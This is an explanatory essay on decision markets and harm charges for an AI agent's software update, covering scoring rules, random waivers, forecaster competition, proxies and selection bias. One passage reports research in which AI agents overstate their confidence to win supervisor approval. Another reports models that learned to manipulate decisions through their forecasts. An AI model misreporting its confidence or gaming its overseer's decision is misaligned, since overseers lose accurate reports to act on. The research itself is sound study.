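The proof is short. Let φₐ be the probability of action a, and let qₐ(o) be the trader's own probability of outcome o if the decision-maker takes that action. The trader changes the forecast for action a from r′ₐ to rₐ. The scoring rule s is strictly proper, which means that an honest report is her only best report. Her expected payment is

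Σₐ φₐ Σₒ qₐ(o) × [s(rₐ, o) − s(r′ₐ, o)] / φₐ

The φₐ at the front is the chance that the market on action a counts. The φₐ at the end is the sponsor's correction. They cancel, leaving

Σₐ Σₒ qₐ(o) × [s(rₐ, o) − s(r′ₐ, o)]

This is what she would expect if the sponsor could try every action and settle every market. φ no longer appears in the formula, so she gains nothing by making one action more likely than another. She can only choose the forecasts rₐ, and because s is strictly proper, she does best by setting each one equal to her belief.

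In their 2014 article, Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect a question that the assistant is unlikely to pick. But if every question has some chance of being picked, and less likely questions count for proportionally more, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked every question.

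Traders need to trust only that each action's probability is above zero and that the sponsor will divide by the correct probability, so they don't need to know the probabilities in advance. The sponsor can set them after seeing the closing prices, making a promising action much more likely than a bad one.

A payment rule is strictly proper if each trader's only best report is her own belief. This requires full support, meaning that the decision-maker gives every action some chance of being taken, whatever the closing prices. Suppose instead that at some closing prices the decision-maker never takes action k, and consider two traders who differ only in their beliefs about k. The market on k has no chance of counting, so any given report has the same expected payment for both traders, and a report that is best for one is best for the other. A strictly proper rule would have to give them different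 best reports, so no payment rule can be strictly proper without full support. Othman and Sandholm's result for markets is a special case, because a decision rule that always takes the best-looking action gives every other action a probability of zero.

In the library market, a trader who thinks an outage is 10% likely and one who thinks it is 60% likely both expect to earn exactly zero from any report that leaves the price above five cents. Their pay is therefore the same whether the danger is moderate or extreme.

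### The price of a small probability

Dividing the payments by a small probability makes them large. *Evidence Markets* (2026) treats a sponsor's loss in an ordinary market as the cost of collecting information. If the update has only a 10% chance of going ahead, the $35,066 limit on that loss rises tenfold. Chen and colleagues show that if the decision rule lets the probability of some action get arbitrarily close to zero, the worst-case loss has no limit.

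They also work out the smallest probability of choosing each action that a given budget allows. This minimum is the largest payment the sponsor could owe in the action's market before scaling, divided by the sponsor's budget. If the minimums add up to more than one across all the actions, no rule fits the budget. Otherwise, the sponsor can give all the remaining probability to the action it prefers.

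Suppose the library's sponsor has $1 million. At a closing price of $0.10, the largest unscaled payment is $12,040, so the update must go ahead at least 1.2% of the time. At $0.50, the largest payment is $28,134 and the minimum is 2.8%. At $0.99, the minimum is 3.5%. This is awkward in a harm market, because a sponsor with a fixed budget must let the update go ahead more often when the forecast is more alarming.

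### What "myopic" leaves out

A decision market with these payments is myopically incentive compatible. This means a trader who considers only the payment for her current forecast expects to earn the most by reporting what she believes, even if a false report would change the probability of each action.

The guarantee does not cover a trader who plans ahead and misleads others in order to trade against them later. Earlier research found that prices in ordinary markets can eventually reflect everything traders know despite such tactics. Chen and colleagues extend this result to decision markets only where a trader's private information about one action reveals nothing about the others. The library would often not meet this condition, because the old and new versions share most of their code, and a developer who discovers a fault in the shared part learns something about both markets. The 2014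 article leaves open whether prices reflect all the information in such cases.

It also takes the traders' knowledge as given and leaves out the work of acquiring it. Somebody has to read the update before the market price can reflect its 10% chance of an outage. If that takes two days, an expected $530 is poor pay.

The payments also don't correct for anything a trader stands to gain or lose outside the market. The sponsor controls the score and can divide it by φ so that the probabilities cancel, but it can't do the same to the agent's $50,000 or to the losses of a firm that uses the library.

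Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* for AI agents that must state their confidence before acting. A supervisor approves the action if the stated confidence is high enough, and the agent earns reward both for accurate confidence and for acting. They prove that the reward for acting undermines the incentive for accuracy. Suppose an agent has an 85% chance of success but needs to report 90% to get approval. If its accuracy penalty is the squared error, exaggerating raises the expected penalty by 0.05², or 0.0025, times the weight on accuracy. Whenever the reward for acting is larger than that, the agent overstates its confidence. Their experiment, covering 540 configurations, confirmed all five hypotheses they tested, and they repeated it on two more families of open-weights models. They note that the largest measured effects come from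 a method that inflates effect sizes.

Lovén and colleagues point out that choosing the action at random, as Chen and colleagues do, does not help in their own setting, because the reward for acting belongs to the agent and the designer cannot rescale it. Random choice can make a disinterested trader honest, but a trader who cares whether the update goes out may still have good reason to lie.

### Waiving the charge in one case out of a hundred

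The agent chooses whether to push the update, so the sponsor of a harm market can influence that choice only through the charge. One way to apply the remedy is to waive the charge at random.

On Thursday, after trading closes, the sponsor draws a number from 1 to 100. If it draws a 1, it waives the charge, the agent pushes the update for free, and the sponsor later settles all trades at 100 times the usual score. If it draws any other number, the agent faces the normal charge and the sponsor voids every trade, even if the agent pays and pushes the update. Traders have a 1% chance of settlement at every price. The honest trader again expects 0.01 × 100 × $530 = $530, which is more than the $323 she would still earn by stopping just below five cents, so she reports the full 10%.

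Trades are voided when the agent has paid and acted because the sponsor could scale them correctly only by knowing how likely the agent was to accept the charge. That probability depends on how much the update is worth to the agent. The sponsor doesn't need to know it if trades settle only when the charge is waived, provided that the agent always acts when acting is free.

The sponsor could lose at most 100 × 10,000 × ln(1/0.03), or about $3.5 million, and must hold that much in reserve. The earlier limit of about $1,350 on its expected payment still applies, because the factor of 100 and the 1% chance cancel.

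Other firms also bear a cost. An update with a 10% chance of an outage does $100,000 of expected harm and is worth $50,000, so each waiver causes a net loss of $50,000. Since one such proposal in a hundred gets a waiver, the expected net social loss is $500 per proposal. Safe updates add nothing to this loss, because they would have gone ahead anyway. The sponsor can reduce the loss only by increasing its reserve.

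| Share of charges waived | Expected net social loss per proposal with a 10% risk | Sponsor's worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,000 | $351,000 |
| 1% | $500 | $3.5 million |
| 0.1% | $50 | $35 million |

For an ordinary software outage, $500 seems a reasonable price. Without the warning, the agent would have paid $30,000 and pushed the update every time, at a net social loss of $50,000.

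Under this scheme, though, the trader would have to post $74,900 for an expected profit of $530. If 1,000 traders each made her honest trade in a different market, about 990 would get their stakes back, nine would lose $74,900 each, and one would win $1.2 million. Wang and Pfeiffer's contracts, which pay 1/φ dollars each, would limit her loss to the $749 she spends, but she would lose that money 999 times out of 1,000 in return for one payout of $1.28 million. The proof assumes that traders care only about their average profit. Few people who read code for a living would see either bet that way. A professional fund might, but it would need thousands of such markets to smooth out its results.

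### How agents would respond to waivers

An agent that would never pay a $100,000 charge still has a 1% chance of pushing an update worth $50,000 to it for free, so filing the proposal is worth $500 to the agent. If filing is free, the agent can file a hundred different harmful updates and expect to get one through, with an expected social loss of $500 per proposal. A $500 filing fee would remove the agent's gain in this example, but to set the fee correctly, the sponsor would need to know what the updates are worth to the agent.

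The sponsor can't solve this by keeping the waiver secret. When a warning matters, the charge is high enough to stop the agent, so the agent will act only if it knows it won't have to pay.

Once the agent learns this, it may behave differently, and traders will forecast what happens in the waived cases because only those cases settle. An agent facing a charge of $30,000 might agree to release the update to a few firms first and file again at a lower price. An agent with a waiver has no such reason to go slowly, so the forecast would overstate the harm from updates that go out under a charge. The forecast could also understate that harm, if the company behind the agent sees that a risky update has been let through and keeps engineers on hand to reverse it. Writing the release schedule into the contract would help with the first problem, but it would be hard to specify in a contract how closely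 a company watches its own software.

### A working design where random actions do no harm

The Replication Markets project used these payments for a question where acting at random is harmless. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted confidence scores for about 3,000 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Each score was to reflect the chance that a paper's main result would hold up if other researchers repeated the study. There was money for only about 100 repeats with new data and 150 with existing data. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, explain that ordinary bets would have caused two problems. Traders would concentrate on the papers they expected researchers to test. And if prices ever guided the choice of papers, traders could distort the prices so that researchers tested the papers on which the traders had most to gain.

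The project therefore gives every paper some chance of being tested and divides the payoffs for a tested paper by that chance. The simplest rule gives every paper a 5% chance, which multiplies payoffs by 20. Markets on untested papers pay nothing. Traders then have reason to forecast every paper as though it were certain to be tested.

The first round attracted 218 active traders, who made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, or fewer than six trades per claim. Liu and colleagues worried that people would lose interest because test results take about a year. They added monthly prizes for survey forecasts, which they scored without the results by statistically comparing people's answers with one another. Their paper, written while the project was still running, does not compare accuracy under these payoffs with accuracy under ordinary ones. The project is good evidence that people will trade under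 such rules when the multiplier is much smaller than 100.

A decision rule can have full support and still leave little to chance. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* describes a separate project in which 162 traders traded on 41 studies. The researchers announced that they would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two others picked at random. Prices determined most of the selections, but any study in the middle could still be chosen.

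*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) applies the method to a problem closer to charging for harm. A group forecasts how each of several projects would affect outsiders, for example through carbon emissions, and then votes with money. A lottery weighted by the votes and the forecasts picks the project. Every project has some chance of winning, so the sponsor can scale the forecasters' payments as Chen and colleagues proposed, and nobody can raise the expected reward for a forecast by voting differently. For two projects, Monroe and Waggoner prove that total welfare approaches the best possible level as the group grows large compared with any one member's stake.

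That guarantee is less reassuring when one project could be disastrous. Monroe and Waggoner measure effects on outsiders as zero or more, so a harm can only be represented as a lower value than some better outcome has. Reaching 99.9% of the best possible total would be excellent when choosing between two parks. But if zero on the scale stands for a catastrophe, the missing 0.1% could be a loss a thousandth as large as that catastrophe.

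### Actions too dangerous to take at random

Now suppose the filed action could cause $100 billion of damage and traders have found a 10% chance that it will. Waiving the charge 1% of the time would cause $100 million in expected harm for every such proposal. To reduce this to $500, the sponsor could waive the charge only once in 20 million cases. Its worst-case payment to traders would then be about $700 billion, seven times the damage it was trying to prevent.

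Making the market smaller does not help. To get the worst case back to $3.5 million, the sponsor would have to cut b from $10,000 to five cents, and the trader's expected reward for the warning would fall from $530 to about a quarter of a cent.

Traders may also not believe the sponsor. Chen and colleagues admit that it is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager to hire the slower developer at random, and they think decision markets probably need a more believable mechanism before anyone uses them in practice. A sponsor that has just learned of a 10% chance of catastrophe would be under far more pressure to cancel the draw. If traders expect it to cancel, they treat the probability of the action as zero, and the incentive to warn disappears. Because the incentive depends on what traders believe, a sponsor might be tempted to promise waivers and never grant any. If waivers were promised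 in only one of 20 million cases, traders could not tell whether the sponsor was granting them, and they would have little reason to trust the promise.

Refusals are much safer to randomise. The sponsor could block 1% of updates regardless of their price, and at worst it would lose some useful ones. For the update with a 3% risk, this would cost $200 per proposal on average. But a refusal settles only the default market. If settled trades were paid at 100 times the score, the trader who falsely raised the default price from $0.01 to $0.06 would now lose about $334 on that trade on average, which makes her trick less attractive. But she could still stop buying just before the agent gives up, and an honest warning about the update would still earn her nothing.

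## Eliciting honest forecasts without taking harmful actions at random

Random waivers give traders a reason to warn honestly, but no sponsor should waive the charge on an action that might cause a catastrophe. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) lists three other ways to keep a forecast informative when it also determines the action: zero-sum competition between forecasters, decision scoring rules and proxy targets. Another approach is to pay forecasters according to how their reports compare with other people's.

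### Forecasters who pay one another

In the library market, the sponsor pays the developer for improving on its opening price only if the update is released, so she wants it released. Hudson (2025) removes that preference in *Joint Scoring Rules* by making forecasters pay one another.

Two or more forecasters report the probability of every outcome under every possible action. The decision-maker takes an action a, observes the outcome o, and gives forecaster i the score

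Sᵢ = s(pᵢ,ₐ, o) − [Σⱼ≠ᵢ s(pⱼ,ₐ, o)] / (n − 1)

where s is a proper scoring rule, pᵢ,ₐ is i's forecast for the action taken, and n is the number of forecasters. In words, each forecaster earns their own score minus the average score of the others. The scores add up to zero. A forecaster who is exactly as accurate as the rest earns nothing under any action, and so has no reason to prefer one action to another.

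Hudson gives the example of a hospital deciding whether a patient should get extra care, which would cut the risk of death from 90% to 20%. A single forecaster does best by claiming that care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds care, and the forecaster gets a good score for predicting a likely death. A second forecaster makes this lie risky, because if they report 20% and the hospital believes them, the patient gets care and the liar loses money.

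This works only if the hospital believes the more hopeful forecast. Under Hudson's main decision rule, the decision maker therefore uses only the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action whose forecast is best. In the library market, the most favourable forecast for the update is the lowest chance of an outage, so the agent would pay the lowest harm estimate anyone offered.

Hudson proves that the decision-maker then takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own. The proof rules out two kinds of lie. Suppose a developer and an auditor both know the true chance of an outage, and the sponsor scores them using the logarithmic rule with b = $10,000.

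If the true chance is 10% and both forecasters say 3%, the update is released for a charge of $30,000. The developer can switch to 10% without stopping the release, because the auditor's 3% still counts. She then expects to take $530 from the auditor. If the true chance is 3% and both say 10%, the update is not released. The developer can switch to 3%, which releases the update, and she expects to gain $365. In both cases a forecaster can profit by switching to the true chance, so neither false report can last.

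A single forecaster who knowingly raises a false alarm now also loses $365 on average and doesn't stop the update. In the ordinary conditional market, the same false alarm cost the forecaster nothing.

The scoring strictly rewards honesty only in forecasts about the action taken. If the true chance is 10% and the update is not released, the forecasts about it are never scored. There is still a limit to how wrong they can be, because if both forecasters said 60%, one of them could switch to just under 5%, get the update released, and expect to take about $5,300 from the other. By the same calculation, any two forecasts between 5% and about 17% are stable. The sponsor learns that the update should not be released, but the quoted charge could be anywhere from $50,000 to about $170,000. The agent refuses to release the update in every case, so the error affects only someone who wants the figure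 for another purpose, such as deciding how much to spend on fixing the update.

Hudson also proves that no other symmetric scoring rule can do this. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the decision-maker doesn't have to tell the forecasters which outcomes it prefers.

### When only one forecaster knows about the fault

Hudson's proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. This assumption is the one most likely to fail in the library market, because the developer may have found a fault that the auditor missed. Suppose she knows that the chance is 10% and the auditor believes it is 3%. Hudson studies two other decision rules, one that averages the forecasts and one that picks a forecaster at random and uses only that person's forecast. The table shows the results of all three rules in this case.

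| Forecast that sets the charge | Charge if both are honest | Agent's choice if both are honest | Developer's most profitable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest | $30,000 | pushes the update | 10% (expects $530) |
| The average | $65,000 | drops the update | just under 7% (expects $468) |
| One picked at random | $30,000 or $100,000 | pushes half the time | just under 5% (expects $323) |

If the sponsor goes by the lowest forecast, the developer forecasts honestly and the auditor pays her for it, but the sponsor ignores her warning. The agent then pushes an update that costs other firms $100,000 on average. Under the other two rules, an honest warning could stop the update, so she again has a reason to understate the harm.

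The lowest-forecast rule looks even worse with a large panel. Adding a forecaster can never raise the agent's charge, so the charge depends on whoever most underestimates the harm. This bias is tolerable when a company is choosing between two products, because the company will soon discover that it was too optimistic, but it makes the rule a poor way to price rare disasters.

Hudson tested the scoring rule on small neural networks, in an artificial setting with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. During training, each model could learn how its forecasts affected the decision. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose. Their accuracy across all actions improved at first but then became much worse, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and results both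 kept improving.

Hudson's second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. The best treatment was to have two copies of a model compete, after randomly switching off parts of the network to make them disagree slightly. This reduced manipulation faster and further than training the model where its forecasts could not affect the decision.

These results are encouraging, but two copies of one model differ far less than a developer who has read the code and an auditor who hasn't. In the main runs, the simulated decision-maker also gave every action some chance of being chosen, so those runs did not test the deterministic choice that the theorem covers. Hudson did try excluding actions of below-median value and found no major change.

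If some random choice is acceptable, competition between forecasters makes it safer. Hudson proves that a decision-maker can limit the random draw to actions it is willing to tolerate and still strictly reward honesty about each of them. The library's sponsor could occasionally waive the charge on updates with a forecast risk of up to 15%, but never on riskier ones. The inverse-probability payments described earlier require every action, however bad, to have some chance of being chosen. But Hudson's result again requires forecasters who share the same knowledge.

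The sponsor needs no reserve for the scores because the forecasters fund one another's winnings, though it can add a flat fee to attract them. Collusion is a bigger problem, because if all the forecasters agree to report a false number, their combined score is still zero. They lose nothing as a group, so even a small bribe would be worth taking. Hudson's earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) includes a proof for forecasters who can coordinate under the averaging rule. The proof relies on the other forecasters being able to coordinate to profit from a liar, so it offers no protection when all of them agree to lie.

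Hudson says in an online comment that a decision market becomes efficient once the sponsor can pair up the people entering it, and asks why anyone would then run a market instead of questioning experts. One reason is that the library's sponsor doesn't know in advance who has read the code.

### Paying an expert in shares

A sponsor that can put a value on each outcome can get good advice from a single expert. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a decision-maker who asks an expert for a recommendation and a forecast, always follows the recommendation, and pays the expert according to the outcome. They prove that a payment rule gives the expert no reason to mislead only if it amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result.

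In the library example, a smooth update is worth $50,000, no update is worth zero, and an outage leaves a net loss of $950,000. The sponsor can put these values on a scale from zero to one and issue shares that pay $1.00 if the update is released and works, $0.95 if it is not released, and nothing if there is an outage. If the chance of an outage is 3%, releasing the update makes a share worth 97 cents on average, so the expert recommends it. If the chance is 10%, the average falls to 90 cents, so the expert recommends against the update and takes the certain 95 cents.

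To learn the expert's estimate, the sponsor sells the shares at a rising price. Suppose the first share is free and each one after that costs a hundredth of a cent more than the last. The expert buys until the next share costs as much as they think it is worth. An expert who estimates a 3% risk buys about 9,700 shares. From that number, the sponsor can infer that the expert values a share at 97 cents and puts the risk at 3%, which gives a charge of $30,000.

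At a 10% risk, the expert recommends leaving the library alone, buys about 9,500 shares and makes about $4,510. Recommending the update would have earned an expected $4,050. The expert therefore gains about $460 by giving a warning that stops the update, and the sponsor never has to release a bad update to test the warning. However, the expert buys the same number of shares at a 60% risk, so the sponsor gets no estimate of the harm from an update it blocks.

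Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no such rule can strictly reward the expert for revealing anything about the outcomes of the recommended action beyond their expected value. They show why with the quadratic scoring rule. Suppose the best action leads to one of four equally likely outcomes, while a worse action is certain to end badly. An honest forecast scores 0.25 for the best action and 1 for the worse one, so an expert rewarded for accuracy would recommend the worse action.

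This is less of a problem for a harm charge, because the charge depends only on expected harm, which the sponsor can read from the share price for any update the expert recommends. But the sponsor couldn't tell whether $30,000 of expected harm meant a 3% chance of losing $1 million or a 0.03% chance of losing $100 million, and it would want to know that before deciding how much money to hold for victims.

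More seriously, the sponsor must know what the update is worth to the agent in order to set the share payouts. An ordinary charge doesn't require this, because the agent compares the price with its own private value. With shares, an agent that falsely claimed the update was worth $200,000 would lead the expert to approve updates with up to a 20% risk.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also conclude that no expert may profit when the project fails. This rules out bets against the project (short-selling), including outage contracts.

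The shares also work with several experts. Each tells the sponsor what they know and what they would recommend given what the others know, and honesty is an equilibrium. Experts who colluded on the recommendation would still want the best result, because they all hold shares. But the sponsor can't pay experts according to how much they change the forecast. In the library example, an expert who has learned nothing and recommends leaving the library alone also makes about $4,510. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying each expert according to how valuable their information is likely to be, as judged before anyone sees it. For instance, a sponsor could pay more for reviewing the code where a fault would do the most damage.

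### Forecasting a test result

The sponsor can also ask traders to forecast something it will observe whether or not the update goes out. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) call such a quantity a proxy in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*. In their simplest version, the decision-maker has private evidence about one of the actions. Traders take turns forecasting what that evidence shows, and the decision-maker pays each one for improving on the previous forecast. It then combines the final forecast with its own evidence and chooses the best action. No payment depends on that choice, so traders can't earn more by changing it.

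For the library, the evidence could be a private test of the update. Suppose the test fails 80% of the updates that would cause an outage and 5% of those that wouldn't. If p is the chance of an outage, the chance that the test fails is

f = 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p)

so the sponsor can recover p = (f − 0.05)/0.75. At a 3% outage risk, the failure contract should trade at 7.25 cents, and at 10% it should trade at 12.5 cents. A developer who knows that the risk is 10% expects to earn about $171 by correcting the price, even if her warning stops the update. That is less than $530 because the test is an imperfect guide to outages, but the sponsor can raise b to make up the difference.

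After trading ends, the sponsor can also use the test result. If the market implies a 10% outage risk and the test fails, the risk rises to 64%. If the test passes, the risk falls to 2.3%, and the update can go ahead for a charge of about $23,000.

Wang and Pfeiffer assume that different people's evidence about an action is correlated only because it all depends on how good the action is. That is a strong assumption here. The original developer found a code path that nobody had tested. If the sponsor's test misses it too, her discovery doesn't help predict whether the update will fail the test, so she earns nothing for it. The update may then pass and go out at a charge that is far too low.

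The conversion from test failures to outages is also sensitive to small errors. Suppose the sponsor assumes the test fails 5% of sound updates, but it actually fails 7%. At a true outage risk of 3%, traders correctly put the chance of failure at 9.2%, but the sponsor converts this to an outage risk of about 5.6%. The resulting charge of about $56,000 stops a worthwhile update.

If the sponsor has no evidence of its own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one forecaster a share of the profits in return for honest evidence, and having the others forecast that evidence. The sponsor must wait for the outcome before paying the first forecaster, who must not trade or collude with the others. A third version gets the evidence from two forecasters by comparing their reports.

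They simulated only the first version, with three learning agents, two possible actions, and no human participants. The agents and the decision-maker each received a clue about one of the actions, and each clue was right two times out of three. After about five million rounds, the forecasts settled, and the decision-maker chose as well as a statistical model that had all the clues. Clues that reliable are far easier to learn from than clues about a 3% risk.

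Wang (2023), in *Decision Markets Implementations*, also simulated an ordinary decision market in which three learning agents could gain by misreporting. Each agent distorted its reports, but the combined forecast was accurate, which Wang calls surprising. This suggests that incentives to misreport don't always make prices inaccurate, but one simulation is weak evidence for relying on such a market to detect a dangerous update.

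### Paying for agreement with other reports

A self-resolving market pays traders without using an outcome. Each trader's payment is the expected profit from the logarithmic formula given earlier, with the last trader's forecast in place of the true probability. Her best report is therefore whatever she expects that last forecast to be. If the last trader will know everything she knows and more, and will report honestly, she expects the last forecast to match her own belief on average, so she does best by reporting that belief.

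This arrangement is attractive for a harm charge. A developer who raises the price from 3% to 10% expects $530 even if the agent drops the update. The sponsor can pay her on Thursday without waiting 90 days or asking a judge what caused an outage. The market could even cover catastrophes that would leave nobody to judge the outcome.

But the argument holds only if traders have a common prior, meaning that they start from the same view of how likely outages are and what each piece of evidence implies. If the developer believes the risk is 10% but expects the last trader to give little weight to her discovery and report 4%, her best report is 4%. If she expects the last trader to stay at 3% whatever she reports, an honest report of 10% would cost her $365. Everyone staying at the opening price is therefore also an equilibrium, and it requires no effort from the traders.

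The last trader also needs independent information. If the developer expects that trader to copy her forecast, she can move the price to 50% and expect to earn $10,754. Two colluding traders could push the forecast close to 100% and collect almost $35,066, the sponsor's maximum loss in the update market. The agent would then abandon the update, so there would be no outcome to show that their forecast was wrong. Ending the market at a random moment makes it harder to arrange who trades last, but it doesn't help if most of the traders are colluding.

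Peer prediction applies the same idea to reports of what people have observed. Trout's expert survey, described earlier, is an example. Wang and Pfeiffer explain that these methods use the correlation between two people's evidence to make honesty an equilibrium. The obvious way to cheat is for both people to always give the same answer. One remedy is to compare their answers over many similar tasks and pay only for agreement beyond what would happen by chance.

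For example, suppose a tenth of all updates are faulty, and two auditors each flag 80% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. If both are honest, they agree on 88% of updates, while one auditor's answer on one update matches the other's answer on a different update 78% of the time. The sponsor pays them for the difference of ten percentage points. Auditors who call every update safe match 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

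Auditors can still agree on a wrong answer by following a shared rule unrelated to danger. If an eighth of all updates are longer than 1,000 lines and the auditors flag only those, they always agree when they review the same update and agree 78% of the time when they review different ones. With that 22-point gap, they earn more than twice as much as honest auditors without looking for faults.

When an action is too dangerous to try, a private test gives the sponsor a more trustworthy estimate of its harm than agreement between forecasters does, as long as the test would catch the danger.

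| Method | Honesty about the action taken | Honesty about the action not taken | Need for random actions | Resistance to collusion among forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scoring rules | Strictly rewarded if all forecasters know the truth | Only large errors are risky | None, though limited random choice can reward honesty about more actions | Weak, because the group's total score is always zero |
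| Decision scoring rules | Rewarded for the expected value only | Not rewarded | None | Fairly strong on the recommendation, because every expert gains from a good result |
| Proxy forecasting | Rewarded for forecasts of the proxy | Rewarded in the same way | None | Strong if the sponsor's own evidence stays secret, weak if it comes from a forecaster who colludes |
| Self-resolving markets and peer prediction | Rewarded if others are honest and well informed | Rewarded in the same way | None | Very weak, because no outcome exposes a false consensus |

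## When the conditional price is not the harm the action causes

A market can reward every trader for honesty and still give the sponsor the wrong charge. The update contract settles only if the agent pushes the update, so if traders are honest, the price is the chance of an outage given that the agent pushes it. If the agent tends to push when the library is already in trouble, that chance will be high even if the update does no harm.

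### Watching an action and imposing it

People who rode in an ambulance this morning are more likely than others to die this week, but nobody concludes that ambulances are deadly. Statisticians keep two probabilities apart in such cases. P(H | A) is the chance of harm H among the cases in which action A happens. P(H | do(A)) is the chance of harm if somebody imposes A whatever the circumstances. If s stands for the circumstances, then

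P(H | A) = Σₛ P(H | A, s) × P(s | A)

P(H | do(A)) = Σₛ P(H | A, s) × P(s)

The conditional probability weights each set of circumstances by how common it is when the action happens, while the causal probability weights it by how common it is overall. The two differ whenever something that affects the harm also influences whether the action happens. The resulting gap between a conditional price and the action's causal effect is called decision selection bias. Hanson says he discussed it in a talk in October 1999.

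It is easy to confuse a conditional probability with a causal one. In July 2026, a scandal hit Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate in Maine. Within a day, the market probability that he would drop out rose from 9% to 96%, and the probability that the Democrats would win the election rose from 54% to 63%. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) divides the nine-point gain by 0.87, the increase in the probability that he would drop out, and concludes that Platner was lowering his party's chance of winning by about ten points. The post notes that this assumes the scandal changed little else. If the scandal had also lowered the party's chance by three points whoever ran, replacing Platner would have raised it by nearly 14.

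Marginal Revolution favors trading the conditional contracts directly, because a trader then needs no view on whether Platner drops out. The trader still needs a view on why he would drop out, because a party that has just lost its candidate to a scandal is in a different position from one that replaced him without a scandal.

### A security fix that looks dangerous

Suppose the library update is a partial security fix. The agent monitors the library's traffic, which shows whether attackers are active, but the traders don't have this information. These figures are again illustrative.

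| | Under attack | Not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Outage risk with the update | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Outage risk without it | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the agent pushes the update | 90% | 10% |

The agent pushes the update 26% of the time overall (0.18 + 0.08), and about 69% of those pushes happen during an attack. Traders who know all the figures in the table, but not whether an attack is under way, will set these prices:

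p_act = (0.18 × 0.08 + 0.08 × 0.005) / 0.26 ≈ 0.057

p_default = (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.72 × 0.01) / 0.74 ≈ 0.012

The charge is therefore about $44,500. Imposing the update regardless of the attack would make the outage risk 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.020, while ruling it out would make the risk 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028. The update lowers expected harm by $8,000 and makes the library safer with or without an attack. If the update were worth $40,000 to the agent instead of $50,000, the agent would not make it because of the charge, and the other firms would lose the protection.

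The traders have made no mistake. Anyone who sold the update contract at its causal value of two cents would lose about 3.7 cents per contract on average, because the contract counts mostly during attacks. A critic of conditional markets, commenting on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, says that even a trader who believes in causal reasoning would not use causal probabilities to bet, since "that's just not how the market resolves."

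There is a case for a third figure. The agent pays only when it acts, so the sponsor might want the average effect of the updates that the agent actually pushes. Those updates carry a risk of 5.7%, exactly as the market says. On the same occasions, leaving the library alone would have carried a risk of

0.69 × 0.10 + 0.31 × 0.01 ≈ 0.072

so the pushed updates reduce expected harm by about $15,400 each. On this view the update price is right and the whole error lies in the default price, which describes a different and mostly peaceful set of occasions.

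When the old version carries no risk, there is nothing to subtract, so the charges add up to the harm that the pushed updates cause. Any single charge can still be badly wrong, because an agent that knows its update is dangerous pays the same as one that knows its update is safe if traders can't tell the two apart.

The bias can also favour the agent, which could lower its charges just by acting when there is no attack. If the agent pushed the same update 10% of the time when under attack and 90% of the time otherwise, the update contract would trade at 0.7 cents and the default contract at 7.2 cents. The sponsor would appear to owe the agent about $65,300 for an update that is worth at most $20,000 to other firms.

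### Putting the market in charge

The dispute over this problem grew out of futarchy, which uses markets to choose policies rather than to set prices. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, published in 2015 by a blogger writing as Anders_H, imagines a market on whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would lead to a nuclear attack on the United States. In its example, there are seven equally likely states of the world, and the winner of the election doesn't affect whether the attack happens in any of them. The attack happens in two of the seven, so its causal probability is 2/7 under either candidate. But one of those two is among the three states where Clinton would win, and the other is among the four where Bush would win. Market prices therefore imply a risk of 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush, and voters who trust them elect Bush even though he is no safer. The hidden cause is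 whether Kim Jong-Un is still in power, which affects both the election and the attack.

Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that futarchy follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be happiest to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory instead recommends the action with the best effects. In the example, Clinton's election would be bad news but would do no harm.

Anders_H thought one remedy would definitely work, at least in theory. The government would commit to choosing the president on a fixed date, based solely on market prices. Kim's hold on power could then influence the choice only through the prices, which everyone can see.

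In June 2025, the blogger Dynomight argued that conditional prices can fail to reflect what an action causes even when the market makes the decision. Suppose there are two coins, and after a week of trading someone will flip the one whose "heads" contract has the higher price and void all bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for a contract on coin B. If other people discover that coin B always lands heads, they will bid up its price, it will be flipped, and she will win. If they discover that it always lands tails, they will sell, coin A will be flipped instead, and she will get her money back.

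Dynomight also offered a theorem about payouts. If a market cancels all bets when the final price is on the wrong side of some limit, no payout formula can make two traders bid differently when they disagree only about the cancelled cases, even though they therefore disagree about the overall risk. The reasoning is much the same as in the proof by Chen and colleagues that payments reliably reward honest forecasts only if every action has some chance of being chosen (full support).

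In the plain library example, suppose both traders think an audit has an even chance of finding a fault and stopping the update, and that the risk of an outage is 1% if it finds none. One trader thinks a faulty version would cause an outage 8% of the time, and the other thinks 60%. Their estimates of the overall risk are therefore 4.5% and 30.5%, but before the audit each will pay only one cent for the contract.

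### What happened when people bet on the coins

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, ran the two-coin example as a real market. Everyone knew the odds from the start and knew that the true nature of coin B would come out 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, the price of coin B quickly rose to 90%. Another user set up derivative markets on the two coins to try to correct the price, but the large gap remained.

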